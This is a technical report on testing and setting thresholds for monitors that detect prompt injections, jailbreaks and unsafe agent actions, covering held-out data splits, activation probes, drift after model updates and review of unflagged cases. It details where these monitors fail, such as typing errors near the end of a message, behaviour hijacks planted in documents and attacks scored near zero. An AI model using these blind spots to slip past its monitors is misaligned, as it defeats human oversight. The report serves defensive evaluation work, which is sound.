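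Training on an attack's text seems to matter less than training on the form of input that carries it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the cases with the other nine. With so few unfamiliar attacks, this comparison could miss a small benefit from having trained on the text. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources that contained such examples.

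A search for copied text can prove that training and test data overlap, but finding no copies does not show that the test is independent. The search also misses paraphrases, and Liu could run it on only two of the fifteen detectors because too little data had been published for the others.

### Rankings that change with the test

Even when developers train without outside sources, the best detector can depend on which outside source they use for testing. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts from three public datasets. They tested them on 149 other prompts from those datasets and on three outside collections of 678 to 3,986 prompts, and repeated the experiment with three random divisions of the training sources. Their main score, macro-F1, averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts and is 1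 for a perfect detector.

On prompts from the training sources, a model that counts words and word pairs scored 0.60, while RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.95. On a collection of prompt injections and hard negatives, the word-counting model scored highest, at 0.81. Adding flags for typical attack phrases lowered its score to 0.62, probably because the hard negatives contain the same phrases.

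At a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, RoBERTa caught 96% of attacks from the training sources but only 58% of those in a collection that combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions.

Two of the three outside tests take all their attacks from one dataset and all their harmless prompts from another, so differences in style can raise or lower a detector's score for reasons unrelated to the threat. A better outside test would take both classes from each source. The test set from the training sources has only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and results at a 1% false-alarm rate mean little.

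### Ordinary typing errors

All the examples in a dataset may also share a property that real traffic lacks, such as careful typing. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. The researchers used 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets to train probes to detect malicious prompts. They then added a mix of wrong letters, misplaced capitals and changed punctuation to the test prompts, averaging 3.3 character edits per prompt.

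At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks in the original prompts and 85.4% after the edits. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who looked at AUROC alone would hardly have noticed the drop in detection.

The probe is vulnerable because it reads activations only at the end of the user's message. A wrong letter rotates the activation vector at that word by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, but most of the added errors were near the end of the message. Probes that combine activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points.

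David and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the single reading point. Training on prompts with random typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and reading at the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6.

A probe that withstands one pattern of typing errors may not withstand another. When the researchers put an error in every second word, a probe that gives every token equal weight lost 16.8 points, compared with 0.3 in the first test. A probe with learned weights lost 3.8 points when every second word had an error. Both patterns are stress tests, and the researchers do not claim that either matches how people type. They tested the probes on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

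Changing the data source reduced detection far more than the typing errors did. On seven held-out datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, the linear probe caught only 38.9% of attacks in the original text, even with the threshold reset for each dataset to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Choosing what to hold out

Different ways of splitting the data expose different weaknesses:

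| Split by | Test data | What it can expose | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | A random share of every source | Memorised examples, if no near-copies cross the split | Shortcuts present in both parts |
| Source | One whole dataset | Reliance on the style of one dataset | Shortcuts that several datasets share |
| Threat type | Every example of one attack family | Weakness against families missing from training | Reliance on a style that all the families share |
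| Application | All data from one product | Reliance on a product's formats, tools or account names | Shortcuts built into every simulated product |
| Date | Everything after a cut-off date | Weakness against newer attacks and changed traffic | Changes after the test period |

Fomin compared holding out one dataset from training with holding out a whole family of attacks. For harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% when one dataset was held out to 44.6% when both datasets in the family were. Because the two datasets are similar, holding out only one overstated how well the probe handled new requests. For jailbreaks, accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.8% to 69.8%.

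A split by date comes closest to how developers use a monitor, since they always train it on older data than it will process. This split needs reliable dates for when each attack first appeared, because a new dataset can contain old attacks. Dates can also rule out memorisation. Liu tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data end in December 2023, as a prompted monitor on AgentDojo, which was released six months later. The model could not have memorised the benchmark's attacks, and it caught 55% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

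Holding out a whole source gives too pessimistic an estimate when the monitor will be used on the same source it was trained on. A bank that trains a monitor on its own assistant's traffic and uses it only there should hold out tasks, users or attack templates within that traffic. Kale and Vishwanath's tests on applications seen in training work this way. They also left out test attacks that shared a clean twin with a training attack, so that no probe was tested on a harmless moment it had trained on.

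Testing on a held-out source can also be too pessimistic when that source contains the only examples of a threat. The test then measures the combined effect of a new source and a threat type missing from training, although the finished monitor would train on that threat. Some held-out sources are also irrelevant to the product. The 17.4% false-alarm rate on Enron emails matters for the email assistant but is weak evidence of how a monitor for a coding tool would perform.

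Most products will receive both familiar and unfamiliar threats, so developers can estimate the overall miss rate by weighting the miss rate for each kind by its share of attacks. The linear probe of David and colleagues missed 2.6% of attacks under a random split and 61.1% on the held-out mixed datasets. If 10% of attacks in operation resemble those from a new source, the overall miss rate would be about 8.5%. If half do, it would be about 32%. These estimates are rough because the 61.1% figure comes from only seven datasets.

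Held-out sources also lose their value if the developer uses them to make design choices. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer the probe reads by comparing accuracy on held-out datasets, which probably makes the reported scores slightly too high. A developer who compares designs this way needs to keep another source unused until the design is final, then run the last test on it.

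## Choosing data to set the alarm threshold

When David and colleagues tested probes on held-out datasets, they reset the threshold for each dataset to keep false alarms at 1%. But a developer has to choose a threshold before launch, using data already collected. If those data differ from the traffic after launch, even a monitor that usually scores attacks higher than harmless traffic may miss most attacks or raise far more alarms than its operators can review.

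### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Suppose two monitors both give harmless prompts scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but they score attacks differently. Monitor A's attack scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Monitor B's have a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.92.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Attacks A catches | Attacks B catches |
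|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 79% | 99% |

Most of B's attacks score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts, which is enough for a high AUROC, but almost none score higher than 95%. Similarly, the jailbreak monitor that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-3 missed nearly all attacks from the SAA family despite an AUROC of 0.918.

A shift in harmless traffic alone changes the false-alarm rate. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 on average, a threshold of 1.645 flags 12.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5%. Monitor A still catches 64% of attacks, so a test containing only attacks would not show the change. If attack scores also rise by 0.5, the AUROC stays at 0.92 even though the false-alarm rate is 12.6%.

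*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found both problems in monitors that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool output it had just read. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, one probe caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe attempts, despite an AUROC of 0.92. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the study had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance. Even so, a probe that could catch more than about 8% of unsafe cases would be unlikely to miss all 38.

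### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The simplest cautious threshold is the highest score among a set of independent harmless cases. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 59 cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that this threshold's false-alarm rate is below 5%, and 299 that it is below 1%. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases on a benchmark of web agents, which was too few to set any threshold for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

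With only 59 cases, the threshold is higher than necessary. Its false-alarm rate would average 1.7%, so the monitor would miss attacks that it could have caught within the 5% limit. With 1,000 cases, the developer can set the threshold so that 38 of them score above it and still have 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If the monitor scores every step of a run, each run counts as one case, and the run's score is its highest step score.

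These guarantees assume that the harmless cases a monitor sees in use come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies a related method to classifiers that screen email for phishing, makes the same assumption. In its example, a false-alarm rate of 1% means analysts receive 500 legitimate emails a day. If the rate turns out to be 1.5%, they receive 750.

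### Should threats be in the threshold data?

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding threats to the threshold data helps. This earlier evidence comes from three small image datasets, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. The researchers used two networks per dataset and four monitors per network, for a total of 24 monitors. Each monitor had to flag images that its network misclassified.

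Each monitor faced nine threats: three collections of novel objects, three changes to the image (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of deliberate attack. Dang and colleagues took each threat in turn as the target and set the threshold on four different sets:

1. Ordinary images alone.
2. Ordinary images and the target threat.
3. Ordinary images and the other eight threats.
4. Ordinary images and all nine threats.

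They always tested the result on fresh ordinary images and fresh examples of the target threat.

To set a threshold, they tried every position in the sorted list of scores and kept the best one according to a chosen measure. They compared two measures, which combine precision with recall (the share of unsafe cases caught) and specificity (the share of safe cases that raise no alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

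F1 depends on how common unsafe cases are. If they make up 80% of the threshold data, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The g-mean is 0 because the specificity is 0. In 116 of 864 early experiments by Dang and colleagues, the threshold chosen using F1 rejected every test image. They therefore repeated the F1 experiments after duplicating examples of the rarer class to make the classes more balanced.

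Including the target threat in the data used to set the threshold worked best, but adding the other eight threats diluted the benefit so much that the set with all nine did no better than the set without the target. When the threat was unknown, the better measure for setting the threshold depended on the data. Ordinary images plus other threats beat ordinary images alone with balanced F1, but ordinary images alone did better with the g-mean. In a direct comparison of the better option under each measure, ordinary images alone with the g-mean gave better g-mean scores in the test, and the F1 scores did not differ significantly.

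The researchers illustrate this with one monitor facing one kind of attack. Its AUROC was 0.848 at every threshold, because changing the threshold does not change the scores.

| Threshold data | Measure | Unsafe images caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Ordinary + target | F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary + others | F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Ordinary | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
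| Ordinary + target | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Ordinary + others | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

The last row shows how unrelated threats can lead to a worse threshold. The monitor gave some of the altered images high scores because they were unusual, although the network classified them correctly. The g-mean method therefore set a higher threshold to avoid rejecting these images, and the monitor missed 39% of the unsafe images in the test.

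The statistical tests compare rankings over 216 combinations of monitor and threat, so they show which set tends to rank higher, but not how large the difference is. The advice to use ordinary data with the g-mean is also hard to apply to misuse monitors. The networks misclassified between 7% and 27% of ordinary images, so even the ordinary set contained many unsafe cases. But ordinary traffic to a chatbot contains almost no attacks, and without them a developer can't calculate recall or the g-mean.

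The usual alternative is to fix the false-alarm rate. Dang and colleagues compared the g-mean with the common practice of accepting 95% of correct predictions. The g-mean balanced the two errors better but produced more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 32%, as in the fourth row of the table, would be too high for many products.

Later work on vision supports parts of these findings without repeating the experiment. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that threats chosen ad hoc may not represent the real ones. Their method adjusts a detector's settings using only the network's training data. It beat simpler methods for detectors with many settings and did about as well for those with few.

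*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested thresholds for a system that detects cars with a laser scanner. Each threshold was meant to reject enough uncertain detections to keep the share of wrong ones among the rest below a set limit. The share exceeded the limit when thresholds chosen at near distance were used at far distance, and when thresholds chosen in clear weather were used in rain. The AUROC did not fall in rain, so it did not reveal the problem there.

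That result comes from counting every frame of a recording as an independent case, but frames from the same recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, both of their datasets were too small to show that any threshold met or broke its limit.

### Why varied data can help training but not the threshold

The finding that unrelated threats make a threshold worse is consistent with the evidence that varied examples help training. Training adjusts many weights, so a monitor can often learn to detect a new kind of threat without getting worse at detecting the others. The threshold is a single number, so adding cases with a different range of scores can only move it towards a compromise.

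Suppose the email monitor scores harmless emails at up to 0.5 and emails containing attacks at around 0.6. A threshold of 0.55 separates them. The developer then adds data from a coding tool, where harmless prompts score 0.7 and attacks score 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 now avoids all false alarms in the combined data, but it misses every email attack. The coding data might still be useful for training.

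*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured this difference with a probe for compliance in 20 domains. The researchers fitted the probe and its threshold in one domain and tested them in another, for every pair of domains. The AUROC was 0.943 across domains and 0.952 within them. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produced a median rate of 7% in other domains, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile. A developer monitoring several products may therefore be able to use one probe for all of them, but should check the threshold for each.

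Adding threats to the data used to compute a score can also reduce detection. The monitor that Tehabsim and colleagues examined most closely compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with examples shaped like SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another language model, detection of SAA attacks fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

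### Curated prompts and real users

Developers of language-model monitors often set thresholds on curated instructions, which are easy to obtain and contain no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether such thresholds work for real users. They set one threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset, and another on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They measured false alarms on 500 other harmless ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the results for their main monitor, using thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms in every column except the last.

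| Monitored model | False alarms, curated threshold | False alarms, real-user threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

The threshold set on curated prompts also made the monitor look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, the monitor caught 96.5% of attacks with that threshold, but only 57.0% after the researchers reset the threshold on real-user prompts. It had caught many of these attacks only because the first threshold was so low that it also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

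The excess arises partly because this monitor's harmless reference prompts include other prompts from Dolly, so the curated prompts resemble the reference data and get low scores. The small number of curated prompts does not explain the excess. With 200 prompts, chance alone could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and most of the measured rates were higher. Thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat also gave a lower false-alarm rate than those set on Dolly.

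On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the threshold set on curated data gave a false-alarm rate above 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of monitor and model. Thresholds transferred better between the two real-user collections, though not perfectly. Under a stricter 1% limit on false alarms, no monitor that reads a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

Neither collection represents every product, and the "harmless" labels in WildChat come from an automatic process. For the email assistant, harmless mail from the company itself would be a better source than either. Even a few hundred of these emails could be more useful for setting the threshold than thousands of curated instructions.

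### Thresholds under a new kind of attack

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined what happens when attacks change after a developer sets a threshold. Biswas tested three released detectors of prompt injection and a language model prompted to act as a judge. He set each threshold so that 1% of 399 harmless prompts from one public dataset raised an alarm, then left it unchanged. Only about four prompts scored above each threshold, so a different sample could have moved it noticeably.

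| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Injections from the original dataset | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Harmful content injected into documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Behaviour hijacks in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | | |
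| Harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

A behaviour hijack changes what the model does without adding harmful content. All four detectors did badly on these attacks, but three of them already missed more than half of the attacks in the original dataset.

When the detectors missed an attack, they usually gave it a score close to zero. Biswas defines severity as one minus the score, averaged over all missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever he could estimate it. An application that reads the score as a probability would treat these attacks as almost certainly safe. A system that sends only middling scores to a second monitor would also let them through.

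This result is partly due to the low thresholds. A missed attack must score below the threshold, and the three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so their severity could not be lower than about 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds. The scores are still poor estimates of the probability of an attack, but the severity figure alone makes the detectors look more confident than they do when their scores are compared with the thresholds.

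A common calibration check, which measures whether scores match actual frequencies, can fail to reveal these misses. When the larger Prompt-Guard-2 was tested on harmful content in documents, the average gap between score and frequency was 0.06 across all cases but 0.91 across attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 cases were attacks, so scoring every attack at zero would add at most 0.07 to the overall average.

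Resetting the threshold on harmless documents did not help the three released detectors. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of those documents, they missed 96% to 100% of behaviour hijacks. Their AUROC for these attacks was 0.42 to 0.63, so no threshold could separate hijacks from harmless documents well.

The judge had an AUROC of 0.909 on the same attacks, and Biswas attributes its misses entirely to a misplaced threshold. A lower threshold would help, since the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. But if the scores for attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, a judge with that AUROC would catch only about a third of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The judge's scores may therefore be less useful than Biswas suggests, even with the right threshold.

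Better threshold data can't fix a monitor whose scores don't separate the relevant cases. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At their original thresholds, they flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts. With new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, their error rates were still 23–33%.

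Some monitors also produce scores that leave almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a monitor that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of cases a score of zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the monitor kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Putting a cost on each error

A threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates, using weights of 50 for alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for alarms on hard negatives. The data they used to set the threshold contained no hard negatives, so the last weight affected only the test score.

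The team first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The table compares the selected probe design's results under both weightings.

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
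| Disguised requests missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The rates for ordinary short prompts and short attacks show how the weights change the choice. With a weight of 5 for misses, the left column has the lower weighted error:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.7\% + 5 \times 8.58\%}{55} = 1.42\% \qquad \frac{50 \times 0.21\% + 5 \times 16.71\%}{55} = 1.71\%$$

With a weight of 1, the same rates give 0.85% for the left column and 0.53% for the right, so the stricter threshold is better. These are test results; the team chose its threshold by the same calculation on separate data.

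The mismatch between these weights and the published test scores disappears if the team first averaged the rates within each of the three groups (ordinary prompts, hard negatives and attacks). For the attention probe with long training data, this gives 2.37%, compared with the published 2.38%.

The weights apply to error rates, so the cost they imply for a single error depends on prevalence. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, the expected cost per case at prevalence $r$ is

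$$r\,c_m\,m + (1-r)\,c_f\,f$$

where $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses means that $(1-r)\,c_f$ is ten times $r\,c_m$. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one in a million is, it counts as much as about 100,000. A developer who copies the weights into a product with a different prevalence therefore also changes the implied cost of a missed attack.

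A developer who can't quantify the harm of a missed attack can set a limit on false alarms instead. Kramár and colleagues also tried strict limits but found the results confusing, because a tiny change in a probe's false-alarm rate could move it above or below the limit. *Gate AI* (2026) sets a limit of 1% across all its datasets combined, citing operators' reports that users ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. It then finds the threshold that would give a 1% false-alarm rate on each source separately and reports how widely these thresholds vary. If they vary a lot, the shared threshold will flag far more than 1% of the harmless cases from some sources.

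## Keeping the data current after deployment

A threshold chosen before launch suits the traffic, attacks and monitored system of that time. After launch, users and their surroundings change, attackers try new methods, and developers retrain the system, and each of these changes makes different data outdated.

When ordinary use changes, the harmless examples in the training and test data become outdated first. For example, news about a country's nuclear programme can lead many people to ask a chatbot harmless questions that a weapons monitor flags. Running the monitor on a fresh sample of ordinary traffic shows how many alarms the old threshold now raises.

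When attackers change their methods, the threats in the training and test sets become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. For a detector trained only on the first month, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The pace may be different today, because the attacks are old and part of the timeline is simulated. For one source, the researchers drew each day's jailbreaks in proportion to users' votes on a website that collected them. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. Attackers who do adapt could make it outdated sooner.

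### Retraining the monitored system

Retraining an AI system can change which threats its monitor faces, even if users and attackers stay the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) gave an early demonstration of this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network to drive through a simulated city and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and braked when a collision was close. It used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

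Each version drove without the monitor in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This preserved the original hazard, which an earlier false alarm could have prevented in a normal run by slowing the car.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
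|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 was the better driver, but with the monitor active it crashed more often than version 2 at all four levels of traffic. Further training had probably removed many of the hazards that the monitor handled well.

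For example, suppose the old version creates 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes from easy hazards and 20% from hard ones. That leaves 8 + 16 = 24 crashes. If the new version creates half as many hazards, but 20 are easy and 30 are hard, 2 + 24 = 26 crashes remain.

In simulation, version 5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The rate would have been 0.107 if the monitor had still prevented the same share of crashes as with version 2. Recordings of one version's errors are therefore not a representative test set for the next version.

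Terrosi and colleagues present their result only as proof that this effect can occur. The simulation can't show how common it is, because even version 5 crashed every two to three kilometres without the monitor, and the design did not allow the monitor to cause accidents.

### Activation probes after a model update

Activation probes depend even more directly on the monitored model because they read its internal activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then tested the unchanged probes after up to twelve updates per model. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, detection task, update, layer and random seed.

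Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of combinations, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, did so in only 1–3%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and had a drop of this size in 57% of combinations across all updates. The most stable probes, which separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones, had such a drop in 8%. These percentages are rough because all the combinations share the same two models and a few sets of fine-tuning data.

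The updated models' activations still contained most of the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Another way to repair a probe requires no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, and then runs the old probe on the converted activations. In a test of 216 combinations, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. But Duan counts a probe as repaired if it regains half of its lost AUROC or reaches 0.70, so some repaired probes may still perform worse than they did on the old model.

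A model update may make a monitor's threshold unreliable even if the AUROC barely changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined 16 public model updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and kept it for the new one. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

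Eight of those ten cases were in the first half of the study, which mostly covered updates from a raw language model to an assistant. The second half covered later stages of training and new versions of assistants, but it also used a different prompt format, so the type of update may not be why it had fewer cases.

When version 0.2 of a Mistral assistant replaced version 0.1, the probe's false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, while its miss rate rose from 26% to 64%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This change would have been harder to notice than a rise in false alarms, because an operator would have seen only that alarms had become rarer.

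Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and recalculating the threshold. In all nine cases where they report this correction, the average rate came within 4% of its target. Developers can do this only if they have kept the prompts, and old prompts can't account for changes in what users ask.

### Detecting drift by statistical distance

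Developers know when they update a model, but traffic can change without notice, and new cases arrive without labels. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect such changes:

1. During training, store the distribution of each input feature for each class.
2. In operation, collect a batch of new cases and sort them by the class that the model assigns.
3. Calculate the distance between the stored and new distributions.
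4. Continue if the distance is small. If it is large, switch to a backup or alert a person.

One of the distances it uses is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If $F_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the share of training cases with a value of at most $x$, and $F_{\text{op}}(x)$ is the same share in operation, the distance is

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{op}}(x) \right|$$

Suppose 20% of a drone's training images have a brightness of at most 50, compared with 60% of its recent images. If no other brightness has a larger gap, $D$ is 0.4.

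*SafeML* also uses such distances to estimate the model's accuracy, but these estimates can be very inaccurate. On one artificial dataset, a simple linear classifier averaged 59% accuracy, but the estimates from five distances ranged from 76% to 99%. The estimates were much closer for the other four classifiers, which were at least 97% accurate.

The user has to choose how many cases to collect before each comparison. A larger batch can reveal a smaller change but takes longer to fill. Statisticians choose the size with a power analysis, which calculates how many cases a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a change of a given size. For a change in an average, a common approximation is

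$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in each group and $d$ is the change divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 64 cases and a shift of a tenth takes about 1,600. The formula is only a rough guide for distances between whole distributions.

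Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, used power analysis to choose a sample size for a classifier trained on simulated driving in three styles (safe, moderate and dangerous). The largest size it gave was 91. They added a 30% margin and settled on 120 frames, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames per second. But successive frames are not independent, so 120 may be too few.

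To set the alarm level, they measured the distance between the training data and the test cases that the classifier got wrong. They then raised the level in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and compared correct alarms with false ones at each step. The balance was much worse for dangerous drivers than for moderate ones. The comparison was also easier than real use, because it counted only batches in which every answer was wrong and batches in which about 80% or more were right. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the method handles a batch with half the answers wrong.

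The alarm threshold also has to account for repeated checks. A monitor that checks every four seconds, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, will raise about nine false alarms an hour.

A large distance does not prove that a monitor has become worse. If a company opens an office in Spain, a third of its email may be in Spanish, but an email monitor that handles Spanish well will still work. Shire and Kim compared the scores of the same harmless prompts before and after model updates. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged about 46% of the combinations of update, dataset and layer in which the false-alarm rate had neither doubled nor halved.

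They also tried a narrower check, which fits a bell curve to the scores before and after the update and compares the shares above the threshold. This check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised an alarm for only 10% of the others. But it uses only harmless prompts, so it can't detect a new kind of attack.

A dangerous change can also be too small to detect. Suppose 100 of a million emails are attacks, and all the attackers switch to a method that the monitor misses. Only 0.01% of the emails have changed, so $D$ can rise by at most 0.0001 for any feature. At the usual 5% level, the test raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a change this small would take about 185 million emails. A drift alarm is a good reason to label some recent cases, but the lack of an alarm is very weak evidence that the monitor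 still catches attacks.

### Reviewing cases that raised no alarm

Most companies have limited time for review and may spend all of it on flagged cases. Reviewers of these cases can count false alarms, but they won't find threats that the monitor missed. If the developer then retrains the monitor on their findings, every new threat in the training data will be one that the old monitor caught.

Suppose a service handles one million conversations and the monitor flags 10,000. Reviewers also read a random 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find no threats. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 3,000, could be threats. If 500 of the flagged conversations were real threats, the miss rate could be anything from 0% to about 86%. To lower the upper limit to 100 missed threats, reviewers would have to read nearly 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no threats.

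Reviewers can learn more from the same number of reviews by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are often more common. To estimate the total number of missed threats, they need to know the probability $p_i$ with which they selected each conversation. Each threat they find then counts as $1/p_i$ threats:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{missed}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{threats found}} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

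This is the same idea as reweighting a test set. Suppose there are 210 missed threats, 200 of them among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The reviewers read 500 conversations from this group and 500 from the rest. A typical result would be:

| Unflagged conversations | Number | Reviewed | Sampling rate | Threats found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 1 in 20 | 10 | 200 |
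| All others | 980,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,960 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of 200 is close to the true figure. If the 1,000 conversations had been chosen at random from all 990,000, the reviewers would have had an 81% chance of finding no threats, and the standard error of the estimated total would have been about 460 rather than about 150. However, if the reviewers ignored the sampling rates when calculating the total, ten threats in 1,000 reviews would suggest 9,900 missed threats.

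The disadvantage is that the reviewers now know less about the low-scoring conversations. If they find no threats in 500 of them, there could still be up to about 5,900 in total, twice the earlier limit. This matters because monitors can give attacks very low scores; Biswas found that missed prompt injections scored close to zero. If possible, the developer should keep the 1,000 random reviews and add extra ones near the threshold.

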